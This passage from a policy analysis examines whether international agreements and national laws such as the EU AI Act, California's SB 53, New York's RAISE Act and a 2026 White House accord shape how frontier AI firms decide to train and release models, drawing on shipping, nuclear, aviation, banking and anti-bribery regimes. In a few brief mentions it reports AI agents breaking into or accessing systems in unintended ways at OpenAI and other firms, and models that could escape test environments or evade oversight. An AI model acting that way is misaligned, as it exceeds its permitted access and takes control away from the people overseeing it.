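OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its first, answers the older questionnaire. It describes much the same arrangement as the company's Preparedness Framework, in which a group of senior leaders advises management and a board committee has "oversight". It adds that OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft also reviews launches in "certain circumstances".

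OpenAI's report shows that three bodies exist and roughly how they relate to management. The mention of the joint board is useful because it shows that another company sometimes takes part in the process. But OpenAI doesn't identify who in management accepts or rejects a recommendation. "Oversight" could mean anything from a veto to reading a summary afterwards. OpenAI also doesn't explain when the joint board gets involved or whether it can block a launch, and gives no example of a launch that any of the three bodies delayed.

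OpenAI is much more specific about testing. Before it launched its GPT-4o model, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. But OpenAI did not report who decided to release the model, partly because the old question did not cover that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed their next reports in October 2026.

Other reports give less detail. In the later parts of Anthropic's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission from April 2025, most answers just direct the reader to a section of the company's website. Bogen and colleagues, who reviewed the first 24 reports, found this common among large firms with a lot of published material. They point out that a company can change or delete a linked page, which makes it hard to follow its practices over time. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most organisations described their governance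 without clearly separating what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues also suspect that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the most capacity to provide it.

### Panels, institutes and summits

The remaining arrangements affect firms less directly. The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess the evidence for governments, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss it. Chatham House credits the UN with considerable effort but doubts that it has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, especially after spending cuts. It accepts that such talks signal willingness to cooperate and make later cooperation easier. The panel could influence firms indirectly, for instance by persuading governments that firms' internal use of AI needs as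 much attention as its release, but governments would still have to act on that advice.

An international network links the government institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's. The institutes examine models rather than how firms make decisions, but their work might affect a decision more than any of the texts above, because a firm can learn of a bad test result before it releases a model. In August 2024, OpenAI made voluntary agreements on research and testing with the American and British institutes. Because these agreements are voluntary, the firm chooses whether to give access and what to do about the findings. Chatham House notes that public agencies mostly cannot compel companies to hand over their safety test results.

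The United States and China host most of the leading developers, so an agreement between them could in theory do more than all of this. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the US had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. Within weeks the mood had changed, at least in public. On 2 October, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported both the president's rejection of those calls and the White House accord.

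Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary also described an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

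As reported, none of this concerns how a company decides to train or release a model. The incident channel comes closest, because it would depend on what firms recognise and report as incidents.

| Agreement or body | Addresses the decision process? | Binds the firm? | Can outsiders check? | Can it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No, governments choose how to deal with companies | No, it will bind the states that ratify it | Not for decisions inside firms | Only through national law |
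| Seoul commitments | Yes, in general terms | No | Partly, since safety frameworks are public | In principle, if a firm keeps its promise to hold a model back |
| Hiroshima code and OECD reports | Yes, in some detail for deployment | No, though the OECD can delist a firm | Barely, since nobody verifies the answers | Not directly |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | Nothing to check | Not directly |
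| Network of safety institutes | No, it deals with testing | No, firms give access voluntarily | Partly, since institutes can test the model | Sometimes, if a firm acts on a test result |
| US–China talks | No | No | Nothing to check | Not so far |

### Is soft law worth having?

No row in the table passes all four tests, and the entries vary least in the second column. A defender of soft law would answer that binding rules arrive slowly and that much can be done in the meantime. The record supports the point about speed. Governments and companies agreed the Seoul commitments six months after the first AI safety summit, and the OECD replaced its vague question on governance with precise ones fifteen months after launching the questionnaire. The Council of Europe's convention has received one ratification in two years. A Chinese developer also signed the Seoul commitments, at a time when a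 binding agreement that included China looked out of reach.

Soft law has also given firms and governments a common vocabulary. The OECD's form refers to risk thresholds in the sense of the Seoul commitments and to technical standards that firms already use, so companies in Tokyo and San Francisco can at least describe their procedures in similar terms. Bogen and colleagues report that filling in the form can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps, and the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also lists internal benefits that participants reported. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from companies that chose to take part and are describing their own experience, and it doesn't show that anyone made a safer decision.

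The best argument for soft law is that legislators can later turn it into law. California, New York and the EU have already done this with safety frameworks. How much the Seoul commitments contributed is unclear, because Anthropic had published its framework eight months earlier. But the commitments turned one company's practice into a promise by sixteen, which presumably made it easier for lawmakers to treat the practice as normal.

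The case against the Seoul commitments starts with the mixed safety grades of the companies that signed them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic, a signatory, first and gave failing grades to three companies, including two other signatories, xAI and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades measure safety practices in general, not compliance with the commitments. Still, if signatories are at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, an outsider can learn very little from a signature.

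Reporting has a similar problem. The OECD's list at the end of November 2026 included 35 reports from that year, one of them from a Korean preparatory school. It had none from xAI, and none from Mistral, which had pledged in May to file one. Voluntary reporting seems to work least well for the firms that would most worry a regulator, as with the factories Short and Toffel studied.

The promises can also shift to other subjects. The OECD's form cites two commitments from the later AI summit in New Delhi, one on publishing statistics about how people use AI and the other on testing models in more languages. Both may be worthwhile, but neither concerns who can stop a release. When each new promise is voluntary, governments have a reason to ask for things that companies don't mind giving.

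Even so, the new OECD questions could be more useful than the answers firms have given. A legislature could copy the question on who has authority to deploy a model into a statute almost word for word, then add a penalty for false answers and give an inspector the right to see the meeting minutes. Firms would find it hard to argue that the question is impossible to answer, because several have already agreed to answer it.

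## Industries where international rules did enter the firm

International rules or standards cover how shipping companies, nuclear operators, airlines and banks manage themselves, and an anti-bribery treaty has changed management at many exporters. These five regimes are the best evidence against the claim that international rules do not reach inside firms. Much of their detail began as soft law, and most of it gained force only when a national authority backed it with licences or penalties. The evidence that firms adopted the rules is much stronger than the evidence that the rules improved safety.

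### Shipping

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with 459 passengers and 80 crew, according to the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. Its bow doors were open, the sea flooded the car deck, and 193 people died. A crew member had failed to shut the doors, but the public inquiry also examined the managers ashore. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had dismissed the request. The inquiry found the whole company "infected with the disease of sloppiness", as quoted in IIMS's *What next as the International Safety Management Code turns 20?*.

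The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, responded with voluntary guidelines on ship management in 1989, which it turned into the *International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* (ISM Code) in 1993. Governments then added the code to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and it became mandatory on 1 July 1998. Moving from guidelines to binding law took about nine years, even after a disaster that shocked the industry.

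Under the code, each company writes its own safety management system, much as a food processor writes its own hazard plan. But the code also fixes part of the company's structure. The text IMO adopted calls on every company to appoint a "designated person ashore" with "direct access to the highest level of management". This person monitors safety on each ship and makes sure the ship gets enough resources and support. AFCAN, a French association of ship's captains, credits the British delegation with keeping the post in the text. The company must also give the ship's master "overriding authority" over safety decisions. At least once a year, the company must audit its own safety work, using auditors independent of the area they examine unless the company is too small for that.

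The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, certifies both the company and the ship. The company's certificate lasts up to five years, subject to a yearly check. If the flag state finds a major failing, it should withdraw that certificate and those of the ships that depend on it, and the company can't legally operate the ships without them. Most flag states delegate the checking to private certifiers. Port inspectors can also detain a visiting ship, whatever its flag. IMO audits its member states and reports that it has covered 168 of them, or 94 per cent, since these audits became mandatory in 2016.

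On paper, the ISM Code passes all four tests. It covers who makes decisions, binds the company through national law, lets outsiders check compliance, and can be used to keep a ship in port.

In practice, checks on safety management systems are uneven. For IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2024), four experts read 65 accident reports and found that weaknesses in the safety management system had contributed to the accident in 53. In 50 cases, they judged that an inspector could or might have found the weakness beforehand. They made this judgement with hindsight and did not look at comparable ships that had no accident. They also found that one certifier recorded failings in about 9 per cent of its checks and another in 45 to 50 per cent. Unless the two have very different customers, one is probably checking much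 more thoroughly than the other.

The certifiers and flag states have a commercial reason not to check closely, because a shipping company can move to another flag. One company representative told the experts that some flags and certifiers almost seem not to want to report failings, for fear of losing business. Port inspectors partly remedy this because they don't depend on shipowners for business. Of the ships that inspectors in an Asia-Pacific network detained between 2013 and 2023, 39.4 per cent had failings under the code.

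The evidence on the designated person is the most useful for AI. Some seafarers told the experts that the person had little authority or was too close to senior management, and one called the post "relatively toothless". Only seven of roughly 270 respondents raised the subject, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. In audits, problems with the post made up just 0.9 per cent of the failings that certifiers recorded at companies. The experts suspect that auditors have trouble seeing whether a master's authority works in practice, and auditors probably have the same trouble with the designated person's authority.

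Responsibility can also end up in the wrong company. A shipowner may hire a management firm, which then holds the certificate and takes on the duties under the code, while the owner still controls the budget for repairs and spare parts. An AI rule that placed the duty on a subsidiary could fail in the same way.

The experts recommended stronger duties for top managers, a formal procedure for complaints to the authorities, and a right for ships' masters to report breaches directly to flag or port states. IMO has scheduled part of the follow-up, on working hours and crew numbers, for 2026 and 2027, according to its *MSC 110th session*.

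### Did the ISM Code make ships safer?

Thirty years ago the world lost about 200 ships of more than 100 gross tons a year, and in 2023 it lost 26. Reports of serious shipping casualties, however, rose by 6 per cent between 2014 and 2023. The code may have contributed to the fall in losses, but so may better ships, navigation and training. Experts writing for IMO concluded that most earlier studies of the code's effect were inconclusive.

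*A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023) tried to isolate the code's effect using Korean accident records from 1989 to 2020. It split the records into four eight-year periods, one before the code and three during or after its introduction. The merchant fleet's weighted yearly average fell from 143 accidents in the first period to 127 in the last, but the differences between periods weren't statistically significant. The study also found a significantly better trend among merchant ships than among Korean fishing boats, which the code does not cover.

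This comparison is weaker than it sounds because fishing boats differ from cargo ships in many ways besides the code. Mok and colleagues also sorted the years within each period by size before pairing them, which tends to make a difference look more certain than it is. In a separate analysis, they found that serious accidents in the world's merchant fleet fell significantly after allowing for the fleet's growth, but they had no comparable data from before the code.

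*Human Element and Accidents in Greek Shipping* (Tzannatos, 2010) found 12.2 per cent fewer human-caused accidents on Greek-flagged ships after the code took effect. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the drop. Together, the studies are consistent with a modest benefit, but none establishes one.

### Nuclear power

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) binds states, which must pass the laws needed to implement it and submit reports on their measures for review by other governments. Several of its articles concern how organisations work. A state must keep its nuclear regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy, and ensure that the holder of a plant's licence carries "prime responsibility" for safety. It must also ensure that organisations in the industry have policies giving safety due priority.

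The IAEA's separate standard *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016) covers more of the operator's internal management. Under it, senior managers should run a single management system in which other goals don't compromise safety, and should arrange independent assessments of their own leadership and of the organisation's safety culture. The standard isn't generally binding on states, but many national regulators draw on the IAEA's work when they write their own rules.

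Operators also check one another. After the Chernobyl disaster they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to review a plant. WANO keeps its reports confidential so that operators will speak freely, but this means the public can't tell whether a plant's managers acted on the findings. Only the national regulator, and not WANO or a meeting of governments, can close a plant by suspending or withdrawing its licence.

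Japan belonged to the convention when the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down in 2011. Its nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the convention's article on separating regulation from promotion. Years of review by other governments had not changed that, and Japan set up an independent regulator only after the accident. Peer review can show a government where its system is weak, but the government can still leave the system as it is. The regime therefore addresses the decision process well but checks it much less well, unless the national regulator is strong.

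### Aviation

Airlines work under Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted the annex in 2013 to bring together its rules on safety management. An airline must name an "accountable executive" who answers for its safety management system, whatever other job that person holds. It must also appoint a safety manager, collect reports of hazards, assess the risks and check whether its precautions work. The accountable executive seems the easiest part to transfer to AI, because nobody has to work out after an accident which committee was responsible.

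The national aviation authority issues the airline's operating certificate and can suspend it. ICAO can't ground an airline. It audits the national authorities, not the airlines, and publishes scores for how well each country oversees safety. A country may notify ICAO that its own rules differ from a standard, so national rules vary more than the annex suggests.

The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe from its airspace, sometimes including all the airlines that one country certifies. The United States does not let airlines from countries with poor oversight add new services to American airports. An airline with a lax home regulator may therefore have to satisfy a stricter foreign one. Port inspections have a similar effect in shipping. In both industries, enforcement by foreign countries probably does more than any international body to make firms follow the international rules.

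The effect of safety management systems on accidents is hard to isolate, partly because flying had been getting safer for decades before the annex. Thomas (2011) reviewed research on such systems in several industries for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Experts writing for IMO summarise his review as finding that the systems' effectiveness depends on how much effort everyone involved puts in. That is plausible, but it makes the systems hard to evaluate, because a defender can attribute any failure to lack of effort.

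### Banking

The banking standards cover a firm's internal organization in the most detail. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) deals with boards, risk managers, auditors and pay. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, summarizes the principles in *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023). According to that summary, the largest banks must have board committees on audit, risk and pay, and each bank should have a chief risk officer with enough independence, resources and access to the board.

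The board or its risk committee must approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, so a chief executive can't unilaterally fire an officer who objects too often. Managers must tell the board about breaches of risk limits and concerns raised through the bank's whistleblowing procedures. Internal auditors also answer to the board. These rules specify who sits on the committee, what it must be told and who else can tell it. They therefore address the problem in the earlier example, where an independent safety committee sees only what the chief executive passes on.

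Like other Basel standards, the principles rely on national authorities to enforce them. BIS's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) sets standards for the bank supervisors who do this. Supervisors should question a bank's board about its assumptions and meet its independent directors separately, even when nothing has gone wrong. The powers BIS lists for dealing with a bank that ignores its supervisors include stopping new activities, replacing managers or directors, barring people from the industry and revoking the licence. A supervisor can therefore change a decision while the bank is still making it.

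A large bank's home supervisor also sets up a supervisory college, a group that includes supervisors from the other countries where the bank does significant business. Members share confidential information, and the home supervisor can inspect the bank's foreign offices. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the core principles to assess countries' bank supervision. None of these international bodies can punish a bank, so a government can still choose to supervise its banks lightly.

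The best-known test of the core principles found no clear benefit. *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness* (Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011) examined whether compliance was related to the soundness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. It measured soundness with a Z-score, which roughly indicates how far a bank's returns would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, before losses wiped out its capital. It found no robust link between the scores and compliance, either overall or with any individual part of the principles. Compliance wasn't linked to the soundness of whole banking systems either.

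An earlier paper, *Banking on the Principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), was slightly more encouraging. It found that banks had better financial strength ratings from Moody's, a credit rating agency, in countries that complied better with the principles on providing information. The other principles had no robust effect on ratings. Ratings are opinions, and an agency may simply be more comfortable with banks it has more information about. But the result fits the view that a rule on structure achieves little unless information reaches people who can use it.

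A post on the World Bank's finance blog offers several possible reasons for the lack of a clear result, including poor assessments of compliance and poor measures of soundness. The studies also predate the 2015 governance principles and test the quality of a country's supervision, not the behavior of any one bank's board. They make it hard to argue that scoring well against an international standard makes a country's banks safer, though they don't show that a strong chief risk officer is useless.

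### Bribery

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 targets a crime, but it has also affected company procedures. States that join must make it an offence to bribe foreign officials, hold companies liable as well as individuals, and forbid the secret accounts that companies use to hide bribes. Because a company can then face a large fine for what a sales manager does abroad, its directors have a reason to want a compliance department, even though the convention does not require one.

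In 2010 the OECD added guidance on companies' internal controls against bribery, which it updated in 2021. It recommends that a senior officer with enough independence and resources oversee the anti-bribery programme and be able to report directly to the board or its audit committee, and that staff have confidential ways to report suspicions. The guidance isn't binding, but prosecutors in several countries consider a company's controls when they decide whether to charge it or how large a penalty to seek. In 2008 Siemens, the German engineering company, agreed to pay American and German authorities about $1.6 billion over bribery and accepted an outside compliance monitor as part of the American settlement.

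Governments in the OECD's anti-bribery convention review one another's enforcement and publish the results. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2018) examined whether this affected companies, using a survey of foreign firms in Vietnam that let managers reveal bribery without any individual admitting to it. After the OECD began a tougher round of reviews, bribery fell among firms from countries in the convention relative to firms from elsewhere. This is some of the better evidence that an international agreement changed what companies do, though it comes from one country and doesn't show which changes inside the firms were responsible.

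### A code without sanctions

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety and environmental programme, for years had no consequences for members that failed to meet its standards. The industry expanded the programme after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the United States, the main trade association required its members to commit to codes of management practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. During that time members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

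*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other American chemical companies, using public data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that opportunism explains this, since a poor performer could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

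Joining was voluntary, so members' pollution may have followed a different trend even without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this and found a worse result. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The size of that estimate depends on their statistical method, but neither study supports the idea that the code worked as intended. The association later began requiring outside certification.

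The Seoul commitments and the White House accord on AI have much in common with the early version of Responsible Care, but they lack anything like the emissions data that King and Lenox used to check that program's results.

### What these industries had that AI lacks

The table compares the conditions under which each regime works. The entries on secrecy are rough judgements.

| Industry | What can an authority withhold? | Who checks the firm? | Is there a shared record of failures? | Does secrecy between rivals get in the way? |
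|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Certificates and permission to leave port | Flag states, certifiers and port inspectors | Yes, states send accident reports to IMO | Little |
| Nuclear power | The operating licence | National regulators and other operators | Yes, operators share reports | Little |
| Aviation | The operating certificate and access to airspace | National authorities | Yes, from accident investigations | Little on safety |
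| Banking | The banking licence | Supervisors | Partly, supervisors share some confidential data | Somewhat, but supervisors can see the secrets |
| Bribery | Little, the main threat is prosecution | Prosecutors | Partly, from court cases and settlements | A lot, since bribes are hidden |
| Chemicals under early Responsible Care | Membership, in theory | The firms themselves | Yes, public emissions data | Somewhat |
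| Frontier AI | Little under international rules | Mostly the firms and assessors they admit | No | A lot |

The first column probably matters most. Ships have to enter ports and airlines have to land, so countries with strict rules can make up for a lax home state. Frontier developers want foreign customers, and a country with a large market could refuse to admit a model whose developer had no independent safety review. But a developer can train a model and use it internally without any foreign government's permission. For those decisions, the home state's rules matter far more, unless governments attached conditions to something the developer must import, such as advanced chips.

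Failures are also easier to see in the older industries. A sunken ship is hard to hide, and independent investigators examine what went wrong. By contrast, OpenAI's engineers were slow to recognise even the 2026 break-ins by the firm's own agents. Without a common definition of an AI incident and independent investigations, regulators can't build the kind of record that led shipping from the *Herald* disaster to the designated person ashore.

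Nuclear operators can let one another inspect their plants partly because they often sell electricity in different places, and because an accident at one plant damages them all. An accident at one AI developer would also damage the others, but AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting engineer from a rival might learn something worth billions. An AI equivalent of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) would therefore have to strictly limit what visitors could see. Banking offers a better model, since banks compete fiercely and still open their books to supervisors who must keep them confidential. A similar arrangement for AI would weaken the commercial objection to inspection, though China's reported objection to outsiders seeing training processes would remain.

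AI does have a few advantages. Regulators would have few firms to inspect, and they could build on the safety frameworks, advisory groups and board committees that developers already have. Moving a frontier developer's staff and data centres abroad would also be much harder than registering a ship under another flag. But if just one of the main host states refused to take part, a large part of the industry would be outside the regime.

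The ISM Code, WANO and Responsible Care all followed disasters. That precedent is discouraging for AI, because its first disaster might be very large. The bribery convention grew out of commercial competition instead. The United States banned foreign bribery in 1977, and its companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors from countries that still allowed it. The American government then spent years pressing other countries to adopt similar rules. If a country that hosts frontier developers imposed strict duties on them, those developers would have the same reason to want their foreign competitors bound too.

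## Regional and national rules on the inside of AI firms

Governments can regulate the frontier developers they host, or those that want to sell to their citizens, without a treaty. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that affect how these firms make decisions. The US federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement with the companies, and that agreement is in some ways more precise about a firm's internal structure than the state laws.

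### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to carry such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that frontier models passed years ago. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

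Article 55 contains the main duties. A developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't specify who in the firm should carry out these duties, or who may overrule the people who do.

A code of practice published in July 2025 fills much of that gap. Signing is voluntary, but a firm that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing how the firm handles systemic risk, managing the risk from day to day, supporting and monitoring those managers, and checking that the whole arrangement works.

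The code also describes one way to satisfy this commitment. The firm gives oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The executives who run research and product development manage the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development, monitors those risks. A head of internal audit or someone similar assures the board or another independent body that the system works.

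Separating the executive who monitors from those who build is probably the most valuable part, since a person with a launch date to meet is badly placed to judge whether the launch should be delayed. Signatories also promise to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information, and to promote a "healthy risk culture" in which employees can challenge decisions.

Under other parts of the code, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria it set beforehand. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the judgement, describe how the firm reached its decision and state whether outsiders contributed. So a regulator receives an account of the decision process for each major model, which no international agreement on AI provides.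 But the firm writes that account, and Commitment 8 gives neither the risk executive nor the board committee a veto.

### Signatures, fines and firms based abroad

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. No Chinese developer had signed. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

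Meta still has to obey the Act, and must show by other means that it meets Article 55. Since that article doesn't mention board committees or risk officers, Meta could argue that the EU doesn't require it to have any particular internal structure. Even for signatories, the EU's rule on internal structure is weaker than the fines suggest, because a breach of Commitment 8 is not automatically a breach of the Act, though it would damage the firm's main evidence of compliance.

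Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a firm to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

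The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. Countries similarly impose rules on foreign shipping and aviation firms as a condition of access.

Rules on governance might spread further than rules on products, because a developer can sell a slightly different model in Europe more easily than it can have a chief risk officer for Europe alone. A firm can still divide governance work by region to some extent, as OpenAI's use of an Irish subsidiary suggests.

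A firm can also respond to a region's rules by keeping its products out of that region. Meta's licences for several of its Llama models that work with images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta gives these models away free, so excluding the EU loses it little revenue, but a firm with many paying customers in Europe would lose much more.

### Models that stay inside the firm

The Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, which normally means supplying it to others. A developer might use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed how existing laws apply to internal use and concluded that governance of such use "appears absent". The EU has since published its code and California has passed its law, so the position has improved somewhat.

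The Act arguably covers internal use. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development and use, as well as from its sale, and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) calls for measures throughout the model's life. Recital 97 exempts a firm's own model if the firm uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if this use doesn't affect people's rights. This implies that the Act does cover internal use that is essential to a product or service. A model that writes much of a developer's code, or helps to train the next model the developer will sell, could well be essential in this sense.

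The opposing case relies on the binding articles, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. A developer would presumably argue that much of its internal use falls under these exclusions. It could add that its staff work in San Francisco, not the EU. Pistillo's separate memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), sets out several readings that would bring internal use within the law and tests them against the two research exclusions.

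Suppose a firm trains a model, A, and its staff use it for six months before release. Once A goes on sale, the firm must report on risks across A's life cycle, and a signatory to the code will have promised to assess those risks before using the model. Now suppose the firm keeps A to itself and uses it to produce training data for a smaller model, B, which the firm then sells. B is on the market, but whether A also counts as on the market depends on whether its work is treated as essential to B or as research. The rules seem to cover the first case fairly well, while lawyers could dispute the second for years. The second case also matters more for safety, because the model outside the rules would be the firm's most capable one.

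Such a law could also apply before a sale. An American laboratory must register with the government to hold certain dangerous pathogens, even if it never sells anything. Having the pathogens is itself dangerous, and the same may be true of having a model that can break out of a test environment.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a firm that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Because the law covers a firm once it begins training such a model, it avoids most of the EU's difficulty over models used only internally.

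Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the firm reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how the firm will manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Finally, it must set out the internal governance practices that will ensure staff carry out the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the firm sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

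California uses management-based regulation, as in food processing, so the firm decides most of what its plan contains. The state does not require a safety committee, an independent risk officer or an internal auditor. A firm that honestly described a weak arrangement and followed it would comply.

The law nevertheless makes safety frameworks enforceable. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment. Now the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law may also push firms towards vaguer frameworks, because it is easier to punish a firm for breaking a precise promise than a vague one. $1 million is very little for a company that signs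 computing contracts worth hundreds of billions, so being found in violation would probably hurt it more than the fine.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As with OpenAI's break-ins, the firm must first recognise that it has had an incident. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source besides the firm's own summaries.

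New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban would have affected release decisions more than any other provision in these laws, because a court could have judged the decision as well as the paperwork. But firms would have had to guess what a court would later consider unreasonable, which was a large part of the industry's objection to such rules.

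New York's law still differs in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in setting fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department's staff are used to asking boards what they knew, but the new law provides much weaker powers than bank supervisors normally have.

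### Bills in Congress

There is no equivalent federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were discussing a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own proposal that month. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes part of this proposal as a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national framework. Large developers have an obvious interest in one set of rules instead of fifty, but this version would at least start from existing duties. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that companies should not make the main choices about frontier AI alone, and that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise that no company can match.

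The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes Congress as at an impasse, with President Trump opposed to legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had overtaken the proposals of the House's AI task force.

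### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives instead signed a voluntary agreement, which has been reported under two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the title of the signed text as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both accounts describe the same document, with the same date, signatories and four layers of controls. The agreement fills one page, with a second for signatures.

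Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer is internal monitoring of what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and deployment. The text singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a response to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed in the preceding months. The text does not mention internal use separately, though a firm could hardly prevent such incidents without controlling how its models are used internally.

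The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the firm fixes any problems. The firm is supposed to "empower" this team, but the wording does not require the team to be independent of the people who run the controls.

For the third layer, each company works with an independent external auditor or evaluator of its choice, which assesses the same controls. The wording does not specify how much access the auditor gets, who pays, or whether anyone outside the company reads the findings.

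The fourth layer, an independent board committee, is the best-designed part of the accord. It should oversee the arrangement and make sure the company deals with the problems it finds. The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, so unlike the committee in the earlier thought experiment, it would not depend on the chief executive for information. Its responsibility for getting problems fixed also implies some authority over managers, although it has no explicit power to stop a release.

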